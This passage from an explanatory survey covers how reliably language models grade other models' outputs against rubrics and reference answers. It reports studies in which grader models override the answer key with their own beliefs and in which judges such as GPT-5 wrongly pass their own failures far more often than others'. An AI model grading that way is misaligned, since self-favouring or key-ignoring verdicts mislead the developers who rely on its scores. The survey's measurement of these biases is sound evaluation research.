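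The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average. The judge's scores differed from the reviewers' mean by an average of 10.8 points and correlated with it at 0.76. The judge was neither harsh nor lenient overall, with an average difference of −0.01 points. The 10.8-point gap is within the range of human disagreement, though the comparison favors the judge because the mean of three reviewers' scores is less erratic than a single reviewer's scores.

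The researchers also applied a statistical test of whether a judge could replace a human reviewer. To pass, the judge had to do at least as well as half of the five blind reviewers. On the solutions people had written, alone or with AI, the six judges performed as follows:

| Judge | Share of reviewers matched or beaten | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.60 | Pass |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60 | Pass |
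| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | Fail |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.20 or less | Fail |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.20 or less | Fail |

With only five reviewers, a single reviewer can change the result by 0.20. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 mini runs from 0.15 to 0.95, so neither pass is statistically secure.

All six judges did worse on solutions written by language models than on human solutions, which is a more serious problem for benchmarks. Measured against the case author's grades, GPT-5.4 mini again scored 0.60 on the human solutions but 0 on the models' solutions. Nagl and colleagues also found that the judge disagreed with people most about presentation and about results that a solution reached by a different route from the reference. A rubric is supposed to prevent disagreement over different routes, and the reference solution in the prompt may be part of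 the cause. The judges were more reliable for ranking systems. When each of the other five regraded the work of 12 models, its ranking correlated with GPT-5.4 mini's at 0.92 or higher.

The LLM judge did much worse at grading the Polish exam. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to grade the same three judgments.

| Author of the judgment | Committee's score | GPT-4o's score | Committee, legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (of 30) |
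|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three judgments, but the committee failed them all. GPT-4o gave the worst one, written by the small Polish model Bielik, almost the same score as the others. GPT-4o and the committee nearly agreed on the language of the judgments by GPT-4.1 and Claude, so most of the gap in scores came from legal substance. Karp and colleagues report that GPT-4o's comments focused on surface features and overlooked many of the weaknesses the committee found.

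Three scripts and one model from 2024 can't show how judges perform in general, but they show that a judge with both the official criteria and the right answer can still be wrong by more than 50 points. One likely reason is that the criteria were broad. "Legal provisions", for example, was a single score of up to 30 points for whether the judgment used laws that exist, are necessary and apply to the case, so a grader could give 28 points without looking up an article.

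### Splitting a rubric into yes-or-no items

A narrower question leaves less room for a general impression. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, turn broad qualities into checklists in three steps:

1. People choose a quality, such as fluency, and divide it into parts, such as grammar and readability.
2. They write yes-or-no questions for each part, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" GPT-4o adds variations and more detailed questions, then removes duplicates and questions that don't fit.
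3. The grader answers every question. The score is the share of yes answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

The researchers compared this with G-Eval, a common method in which a model rates each quality on a scale, usually 1 to 5. Twelve language models graded summaries and chat replies by both methods. Measures of agreement among the graders included Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two graders.

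| Agreement among the 12 graders | Ratings (G-Eval) | Yes-or-no items (CheckEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, alpha | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Summaries, kappa | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Chat replies, alpha | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Chat replies, kappa | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Checklists improved agreement on both measures, though the gain in kappa for chat replies was modest. Agreement reached 0.67 among the largest open models but was 0.24 or lower among the smallest. A developer who switches between capable graders should therefore see smaller changes in scores when using checklists.

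Agreement with people rose less consistently. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human ratings of summaries increased from 0.32 to 0.50, but for Mistral Large, the best grader, it increased only from 0.52 to 0.55. For chat replies, Mistral Small did worse with the checklist (0.47) than with ratings (0.58). Graders can agree on every item and still miss what people value if the checklist omits it.

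Yes-or-no answers can also show why an output lost marks. One chat reply scored 0.88 for naturalness because it met seven of eight items, failing only the one on whether every sentence related to the topic. Lee, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the format works less well for long texts, where the first half may deserve a yes and the second half a no.

Experts wrote the rubric for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical advice. The benchmark has 5,000 health conversations, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote criteria for individual conversations, and 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many of them. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, so a response can lose points for being harmful as well as gain them for being useful. A language model decides only whether the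 response meets each criterion.

Even then, physicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of their yes-or-no verdicts on the consensus criteria. Usually two physicians graded each case, and they split on 22.5% of cases. They disagreed on 28% of cases in which the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, against 13% where there was no such uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no difference, with disagreement also at 13%. A better-specified question can therefore reduce disagreement, although missing information and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation. GPT-4.1, as the grader, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other.

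### Choosing the items and their weights

A rubric item can be precise and still be the wrong thing to check. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one clinical error, such as a wrong dose, into each of a set of answers to medical questions. Twelve clinicians reviewed a sample and said in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored the original and altered answers with the benchmarks' own rubrics.

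On HealthBench, the most common result was a tie. With ties counted as half a win, the original beat the altered version 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. HealthBench's rubrics had about 11 criteria per question. HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark with about two, did little better than chance. Clinicians agreed strongly that wrong doses and numerical thresholds mattered, yet the rubrics were among the worst at detecting them, because the rubric writers hadn't anticipated those mistakes.

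The items that did catch errors were mostly factual. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues used detailed rubrics to tell correct answers from subtly false ones. When they removed the items about specific medical facts, the success rate fell from 79% to 66%, again counting ties as half. Much of a rubric's ability to catch false statements therefore comes from the ground truth it contains. But an answer key, like these rubrics, can't expose an error about something it doesn't mention.

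The number of items and the weight each one carries are also matters of judgment. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, settled on exactly 30 items per case after consulting experts, partly to keep scores comparable between cases. CheckEval weights all items equally, while in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians set the weights according to clinical importance and the harm an error could do.

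These choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rubric for a reply to someone with chest pain has three items:

| Item | Points | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to seek emergency care | 10 | Yes | No |
| Asks about other symptoms | 3 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Score with these points** | 15 | **67%** | **33%** |
| **Score with equal weights** | 3 | **33%** | **67%** |

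Both graders could be right about every item and still pick different winners. Few doctors would weight the items equally here, but doctors might reasonably disagree about whether emergency care should be worth 10 points or 5, and at 5 points the two systems tie. If the developer publishes the items, weights and individual verdicts, anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the scores with their own.

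## Whether a checker follows the reference it is given

The case for LLM-as-a-Checker assumes that the model follows the reference even when its own answer would be different. Ordinary benchmarks can't test this well. If the reference is "Paris" and the model would also answer "Paris", a checker that ignores the reference gives the same verdict as one that follows it. Their verdicts differ only when the reference conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge.

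### Swapping the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, deliberately created such conflicts. They took about 3,450 questions from four sets: NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). They replaced each correct reference with a wrong one in two main ways.

One question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, and the correct reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces this with an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the set, here Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A plausible swap uses a believable mistake written by GPT-5, here Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The researchers discarded any plausible swap that one of the tested models judged to be correct.

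GPT-4o wrote one answer to match each reference, so every question produced four pairs:

| Reference | Answer names | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon | Lehmann | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Correct |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Incorrect |

People reviewed the swaps and the answers. Thirteen models then graded the pairs, using a common prompt from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. The prompt defines a correct answer as one that contains the important information in the "gold target" and doesn't contradict it. A grader that guessed would be right half the time under either reference.

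The table gives accuracy with the original references and with random swaps. The last column gives the share of NQ-Open answers matching the swapped reference that a grader accepted, which should be 100%.

| Grader | NQ-Open: original | NQ-Open: swapped | SciQ: original | SciQ: swapped | Matching answers accepted after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 98.7 | 91.5 | 99.0 | 85.2 | 98.2 |
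| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 98.1 | 83.5 | 98.3 | 58.3 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.2 | 74.5 | 99.1 | 54.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.0 | 74.3 | 99.5 | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.3 | 71.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.5 | 69.9 | 97.6 | 56.5 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.9 | 69.8 | 92.7 | 35.1 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.5 | 69.7 | 98.6 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.7 | 66.4 | 95.0 | 45.7 | 58.1 |
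| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.6 | 64.8 | 92.2 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.6 | 64.2 | 96.0 | 36.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 96.5 | 59.2 | 98.5 | 49.8 | 26.8 |

Most of the graders were nearly perfect with the original references but far worse after a random swap. Six of them did worse than guessing on SciQ. Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less, by 1 to 13 percentage points on NQ-Open and 1 to 22 points on SciQ.

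The usual error was to reject an answer that repeated the reference. GPT-4o accepted 94.5% of NQ-Open answers that matched the original reference, but only 26.8% of those that matched a randomly swapped one. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended instead to accept answers that contradicted the reference. On SciQ, the smaller reasoning model gave credit for agreeing with either the reference or its own knowledge. It accepted 93% of the answers that matched the swapped reference and 76% of the true answers that contradicted it.

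Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is general and that larger models have it too. Their figures support this for models without built-in reasoning, but GPT-5 is a clear exception. Its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets, with either kind of swap. Reasoning also helped at a fixed size, since the random swap lowered accuracy on NQ-Open by 29 points for Qwen3 30B but by only 7 for the reasoning version. A developer can therefore avoid most of the problem by choosing the right grader, at least for short factual answers. The experiment didn't include GPT-5 mini, the checker in DDR-Bench.

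### Strong beliefs and weak ones

The graders overrode the reference most often when they were likely to have learned the relevant facts well. Swapping in a famous person's name reduced accuracy more than swapping in an obscure person's name. On FreshQA, accuracy fell more for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned well.

The researchers also collected questions that a grader had itself answered wrongly, and used its wrong answer as the swapped reference. Accuracy was then almost the same with the original and swapped references. The researchers interpret this as evidence that graders can do the task when the reference agrees with their own answer. But on these questions the original reference contradicted the grader's answer, and accuracy was still about as high. The grader probably had little confidence in the answers it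 got wrong, so it followed the reference instead.

This would also explain why, in the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, a human-written reference helped GPT-4o so much on questions it had answered wrongly. The reference was correct there, whereas in the swap experiment the reference was wrong and the model was usually right. Checkers seem to follow a reference most reliably on questions they would otherwise get wrong.

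### Telling the grader to obey

One remedy is a firmer instruction, such as "Do not rely on external knowledge" in the grading prompt of *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026). Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested a similar instruction and three other remedies on GPT-4o. The table shows how much accuracy fell after a swap, averaged over the four question sets.

| Prompt | Random swap: fall in points | Plausible swap: fall in points |
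|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36 | 14 |
| Orders the grader to use only the reference | 24 | 12 |
| Gives examples graded against swapped references | 34 | 16 |
| Asks for reasoning before the verdict | 39 | 8 |
| Asks for reasoning several times and takes a majority vote | 41 | 6 |

No prompt removed the problem. The direct order helped most with random swaps, though two-thirds of the drop remained. Asking for reasoning helped with plausible swaps but worsened results for random swaps on three of the four sets.

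To find out why, the researchers read 50 cases in which asking for reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the grader had relied on its own knowledge. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the swapped reference and the answer being graded were "Bing Russell". GPT-4o reasoned that the right answer was Shere Khan and that the answer being graded repeated the reference's mistake, so it marked that answer incorrect.

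GPT-4o had the largest drop of the thirteen models on NQ-Open, so these results can't show how well a direct instruction would work on a grader that follows the reference more often. The researchers suggest training graders on examples where the reference contradicts their own knowledge, but they didn't test this.

### Why a wrong key is a fair test

Most people would also hesitate if an answer key named Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, and might suspect a clerical error. It may seem unfair to penalize a model for noticing that a reference is absurd.

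However, a checker's job is to report whether two statements agree, and the answer "Bing Russell" agrees with the reference "Bing Russell" whoever the enemy really was. The way the researchers built each pair determines the right verdict, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The answers are also the same under both references, so any change in accuracy comes from changing the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that some swaps look implausible, but argue that a checker should follow its instructions regardless.

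The objection is stronger as a criticism of the prompt. The prompt allowed the grader to answer only "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", with no option for an answer that matched a reference the grader judged wrong. A grader that silently overrides the key may sometimes make a score more accurate, but the developer can't tell when it has done so. Plausible swaps are better than random ones for predicting errors in real evaluations, since few answer keys contain mistakes as strange as the random ones.

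### Conflicts outside the laboratory

A model can disagree with an unaltered reference because facts change after the model's training ends. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark on South Korean fire-safety law, which a 2022 reform reorganized, and warns that models such as GPT-4o often state obsolete standards. Such a model, used as a checker, may reject an answer that correctly gives the current rule.

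Some questions also have different accepted answers in different regions, and the key may record one while the checker has learned another. In other tests, developers create the conflict deliberately. To find out whether a system reads its documents, a developer might edit an article to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome and record "Rome" as the reference. A checker that accepts only "Paris" would then fail the systems that read the article and pass those that relied on memory.

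A checker should be less likely to override a reference based on private data, because its training probably didn't cover facts such as whether a particular patient in DDR-Bench is allergic to shrimp. Outdated facts may also cause fewer problems than the random swaps suggest, since the drops were smaller on fast-changing questions.

### Early results on trivia

A checker has to recognize when an answer matches the reference as well as defer to it, and early checkers made errors even on easy questions. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine models answer 400 questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA. Eleven language models and two simple programs then graded the answers against lists of accepted ones. One program required an exact match, and the other looked for an accepted answer anywhere in the response.

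The task left little room for opinion. Individual human graders agreed with the human majority 98.5% of the time, and their Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement like Cohen's kappa, was 0.96. The best language model, Llama 3 70B, reached 0.88. Even automated graders with a Scott's pi above 0.8 sometimes gave a system a score up to 5 points away from the human one.

The graders caught wrong names far more reliably than vague ones. One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, and an answer that listed "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers counted as underspecified. GPT-4 Turbo correctly rejected 98% of answers with a wrong name but only 34% of underspecified ones, and Llama 3 70B rejected 97% and 23% of them, respectively. Some weaker graders sometimes rejected an answer copied word for word from the reference list, or accepted "Yes" or "Sure"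 as the answer to any question.

The program that searched for an accepted answer agreed with people much less on individual answers (a Scott's pi of 0.64). But its errors were consistent enough across the nine models that its ranking of them nearly matched the human one, with a correlation of 0.99.

### Disputed answers in VerifierBench

A checker's average accuracy on easy questions is a poor guide to how well it grades difficult matches, such as two formulas that look different but are equal. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu and colleagues built a test of such cases, VerifierBench. They collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. Three Qwen2.5 models graded each response against its reference, and the researchers discarded those on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the rest using several prompts.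 People labeled the responses still in dispute, and most of the valuable ones went into the test.

They also trained their own checkers, called CompassVerifier, on difficult examples. The training data included equivalent versions of the same formula, examples based on common grading errors, and many differently worded prompts. The table gives accuracy on VerifierBench.

| Checker | Mathematics | Knowledge | Average of four subjects |
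|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.9% | 79.8% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4% | 80.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.6% | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| CompassVerifier 3B | 76.3% | 87.9% | 85.0% |
| CompassVerifier 32B | 84.1% | 95.1% | 90.8% |

The researchers removed the easy cases, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary evaluations. They also removed proofs, open-ended problems and numerical answers where the acceptable margin was unclear, which leaves out some of the hardest grading decisions. A checker that rejected every response would be right about 60% of the time, so GPT-4.1's accuracy of 66.6% in mathematics is unimpressive.

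CompassVerifier had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection process as the test, although Liu and colleagues made sure that no test item appeared in it. But it also did well on the difficult part of VerifyBench, a test by other researchers, where its 32B version scored 89.7% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.8%. Specialized training improves matching, even in small models. We don't know whether it also makes a checker follow a reference that conflicts with the checker's own answer, because CompassVerifier wasn't among the thirteen models in the swap experiment.

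Whether an answer matches can depend on the question as well as the reference. If the question asks for a simplified expression, an unsimplified but mathematically equal answer should fail. If the reference lists several items, a response needs only one when they are alternative answers, but needs all of them when the question asks for the full set.

### Research reports and coding runs

Agents produce much longer outputs, and the evidence for a verdict may be scattered through them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark that tests whether graders can find that evidence. Each of its 2,458 items pairs an output with one written criterion and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. The outputs include research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and records of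 coding agents at work, which average 49,400.

Some of the criteria concern format, logic or the use of tools rather than recorded facts. But the researchers removed those that were subjective or that nobody could verify from the evidence provided, so the grader's job is close to a checker's. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the grader passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. A grader that guessed would score 50%.

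| Grader | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.8% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best graders were about as accurate as people, even though the comparison favors people because their own labels helped determine the final verdicts. The weaker models graded research reports adequately but were much less reliable on coding runs.

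Peng and colleagues found that graders mainly erred by accepting partial evidence as full satisfaction of a criterion or by adding requirements the criterion didn't contain. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding runs, treating optional steps as compulsory, but lenient with research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 did the reverse. The mistakes of the three leading graders overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding runs, so two checkers with similar accuracy can disagree about which outputs deserve credit.

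Checking several criteria in one call saves money, but on coding runs every tested model became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Taking the majority of three to five repeated verdicts helped, but further votes added little.

### One checker's errors in numbers

The fire-safety study shows how a checker's errors affect a reported score. Chae and colleagues collected real questions and the official replies from a government website. GPT-4o answered the questions, then graded its own answers against those replies, giving 1 if an answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive", and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers also graded the answers, and the agreement between them was κ = 0.88.

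| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checker: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| **Checker: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| **Total** | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The checker and the people agreed on 88.3% of answers (61.2% + 27.1%). They would agree on about 55% by chance, so κ is about 0.74, which is lower than the agreement between the two people.

The two error rates come from the columns:

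TPR = 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.85

FPR = 0.9 / 28.0 = 0.03

The checker rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted 3% of the wrong ones. As a result, it scored the system at 62.1%, while people scored it at 72.0%. At the same error rates, the shortfall would be larger for a better system, because the checker would have more correct answers to reject. A system that was right 90% of the time would score about 77%, and one that was right 40% of the time would score about 36%.

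Chae and colleagues trace most of the false rejections to brief official replies. When GPT-4o's answer was more detailed than the reply, the checker tended to penalize the additions, while people accepted them. The few false acceptances included general answers that left out something essential, such as the name of the responsible ministry. In a sense, the checker followed the reference too closely, because it treated the reference as covering everything a good answer could contain.

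### Partial answers

An answer that covers half the reference is hard to classify as a match or a mismatch. In *Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025), a human annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each labeled 330 answers to questions about companies' climate reports as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude used a reference written by analysts.

| Human label | Claude: incorrect | Claude: incomplete | Claude: correct | Total |
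|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 83 | 6 | 4 | 93 |
| Incomplete | 25 | 24 | 14 | 63 |
| Correct | 18 | 36 | 120 | 174 |

Claude gave the same label as the person in 227 cases (83 + 24 + 120), or 69%. The researchers call this a hard match. A soft match treats "correct" and "incomplete" as the same label, which raises agreement to 277 cases, or 84%. In the 50 extra cases, Claude and the person disagreed only about whether the answer was complete.

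Incomplete answers were the hardest to grade. Claude agreed with the person on 89% of incorrect answers and 69% of correct ones, but only 38% of incomplete ones. When it disagreed about an incomplete answer, it called the answer incorrect more often than correct.

Soft matching can also hide differences between graders. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had slightly more soft matches than Claude (280), but only 179 hard matches. A developer who looked only at soft matches might choose the cheaper grader without noticing that it was much worse at recognizing complete answers.

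The reported score also depends on the threshold for credit. If only "correct" earns credit, people give the system 53% and Claude gives it 42%. If "incomplete" also earns credit, people give it 72% and Claude gives it 62%. Claude is too strict in both cases, whereas the graders in the TriviaQA study were too lenient with underspecified answers, so an evaluator can't assume that partial answers will push scores in one direction. The prompt needs to define how much of the reference is enough, or the answer key needs to list single facts, as DDR-Bench's does.

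### What would settle the question

Testing swapped references on the long outputs that checkers now grade would settle whether checkers follow the reference. Researchers could take reports whose facts a grader is known to judge true, change some of those facts in both the key and half of the reports, and compare the grader's error rates before and after. They would need to make plausible changes, tell the grader to use only the key, and report results for complete and partial matches separately.

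If the TPR and FPR changed by no more than a point or two after the swap, developers could treat the grader as following its key. If the TPR fell, or the FPR rose because the grader accepted true statements that contradicted the key, its scores would partly reflect its own beliefs, and it would be acting as a judge. GPT-5 has come close to passing this test on short answers, but none of these studies applied the test to a long report.

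## Whether ground truth stops a grader favouring some systems

A checker that sometimes overrides its reference is inaccurate, but it could still be fair if it made the same mistakes with every system. Suppose two systems are each right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct answers from both. It also accepts 5% of the wrong answers from system A and 10% of those from system B. Their scores are:

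A: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59

B: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61

B leads by two points without being any better.

When two systems have the same true accuracy p and the same TPR, the unearned lead is:

unearned lead = (1 − p) × (FPR for B − FPR for A)

Here that is 0.40 × 0.05, or two percentage points. If both systems were right 95% of the time, the lead would be a quarter of a percentage point, because the checker would have few wrong answers to accept.

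Self-preference could cause such a difference when the grader or a related model is among the systems being tested. The measurements below come mainly from judges, so they apply to checkers only where the two tasks are similar.

### Self-preference with objective criteria

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether objective criteria remove self-preference. Twelve models from five families wrote responses, and each model then graded everyone's responses, deciding yes or no on one criterion at a time. The researchers used three benchmarks:

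- **IFEval** has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as "no commas".
- **LiveCodeBench** has programming problems with hidden unit tests, which run a program on a given input and check its output. The researchers turned 5,685 tests into criteria, and the judge had to decide whether the code would pass each one.
- **HealthBench** has physicians' criteria for medical conversations. No program can settle these, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the standard.

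For each judge and system, they calculated an overestimation rate, which is the share of the system's failed criteria that the judge wrongly marks as met. This is the FPR for one system. They then compared the judge's rate on its own responses with its average rate on those of unrelated models:

self-preference ratio = FPR on own responses / average FPR on unrelated models' responses

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge is twice as likely to overlook its own failures as those of unrelated models. Dividing by the rate for unrelated models prevents a judge that is lenient with all models from looking biased. The table gives each ratio with its 95% confidence interval.

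| Judge | LiveCodeBench accuracy | IFEval ratio | LiveCodeBench ratio | HealthBench ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 1.05 (0.91–1.20) | 1.17 (1.14–1.20) | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |
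| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 1.06 (0.92–1.20) | 2.21 (2.03–2.42) | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) |
| Qwen 3 30B | 79% | 1.05 (0.93–1.15) | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.06 (1.04–1.08) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
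| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1. On IFEval, eleven ratios were above 1, but the difference was significant only for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B.

IFEval was a weak test for two reasons. First, strong models rarely failed its instructions, so they had few failures of their own to overlook. GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria and wrongly passed itself on seven of them (22%), while it wrongly passed 15% of unrelated models' failures. Two fewer mistakes would have brought the ratio of those rates down to almost 1. Second, the weakest judge, Gemma 3 4B, passed 96% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed every failure of its own.

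### How an accurate judge can have a ratio of 20

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench but also had by far the highest self-preference ratio. Its own code failed 337 tests, and it wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38%. That is about 20 times its average false positive rate for unrelated models, which was 1.9%. But GPT-5 gave about 68,000 verdicts, so these 128 mistakes lowered its overall accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

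The effect on GPT-5's own score is also smaller than the ratio suggests. Its code failed about 6% of the tests, so if its TPR was the same for all systems, its unearned lead was:

0.059 × (0.380 − 0.019) = 0.021, or about two points

Llama 4 Maverick has a ratio of only 1.34, but its code failed 37% of the tests. As a judge, it passed 78% of those failures, compared with 58% for unrelated models, which gives it an unearned lead of about seven points. An evaluator therefore needs both the ratio and the system's failure rate to estimate how far its score will move. These estimates could change if a judge is also stricter or more lenient with its own correct code, which the ratio doesn't measure.

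An inaccurate judge can also be even-handed. Gemma 3 12B wrongly passed 60% of its own failures and 61% of unrelated models' failures. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness. When Pombal and colleagues set Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a specified level of reasoning effort on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

### Favoritism, hard mistakes and repeated mistakes

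A strong model's coding mistakes may be harder to spot than a weak one's. To allow for this, the researchers compared GPT-5's treatment of its own code with its treatment of code from other strong models. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, the ratio was 6.2, down from the original 20. When they counted only the tests that both models had failed, it was 5.5, with an interval from 3.1 to 12.8. Harder mistakes therefore explain part of the original ratio but not all of it. The result for GPT-oss-120B is less clear, because among responses of similar difficulty its ratio was sometimes indistinguishable from 1 and sometimes above 7.

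The remaining difference could arise without favoritism in the everyday sense. A model that misreads a problem while writing a program may well misread it the same way while grading, and so approve the program without recognizing it as its own.

However, models do tend to be more lenient with responses they recognize as their own. Pombal and colleagues asked nine of the models whether they had written each response. On LiveCodeBench, the overall ratio for a model's own responses was 1.88 when the model identified them as its own and 0.72 when it didn't. This fits both explanations, since a response typical of a model is easier for that model to recognize and more likely to contain its usual mistakes.

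The difference between these explanations matters for checkers. A LiveCodeBench judge has an objective criterion but still has to trace what the code does, and it can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. The experiment therefore shows that an objective criterion doesn't remove self-preference when the grader must work out for itself whether the response meets it. A checker given the reference "12 seconds" and the response "fifty-nine" only has to decide whether the two agree. That is an easier task, and the bias could be much smaller.

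A checker could still override a correct reference and repeat its own mistake. GPT-5, for example, might accept a wrong answer from a related model that makes the same mistake. In the swapped-reference experiment by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, graders mostly followed the correct reference on questions they had themselves answered wrongly, which suggests that such overrides are uncommon. But the experiment used only answers written by GPT-4o, so it can't show whether graders treat answers from different models alike.

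### What happens when nobody has recorded the answer

On HealthBench, GPT-5 was again the most lenient with itself, while both Llama models were harsher on their own responses than on others'. After allowing for how strict each judge was overall, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The researchers compared each judge with a vote that included a model from its own family, which probably hid some of the bias. When they removed that family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

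Judges were also especially lenient with their own responses on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and slightly more lenient on criteria that describe something a response should not do. Facts are easier to verify than good communication, so this gives some support for checking, although the estimate for communication is very uncertain.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models on 620 questions from practicing US doctors. Eight models answered every question. Each model then scored all eight answers for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from first to eighth. The judges had no reference answers and did not see the authors' names. The main measure compares two opinions of the same answer:

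answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

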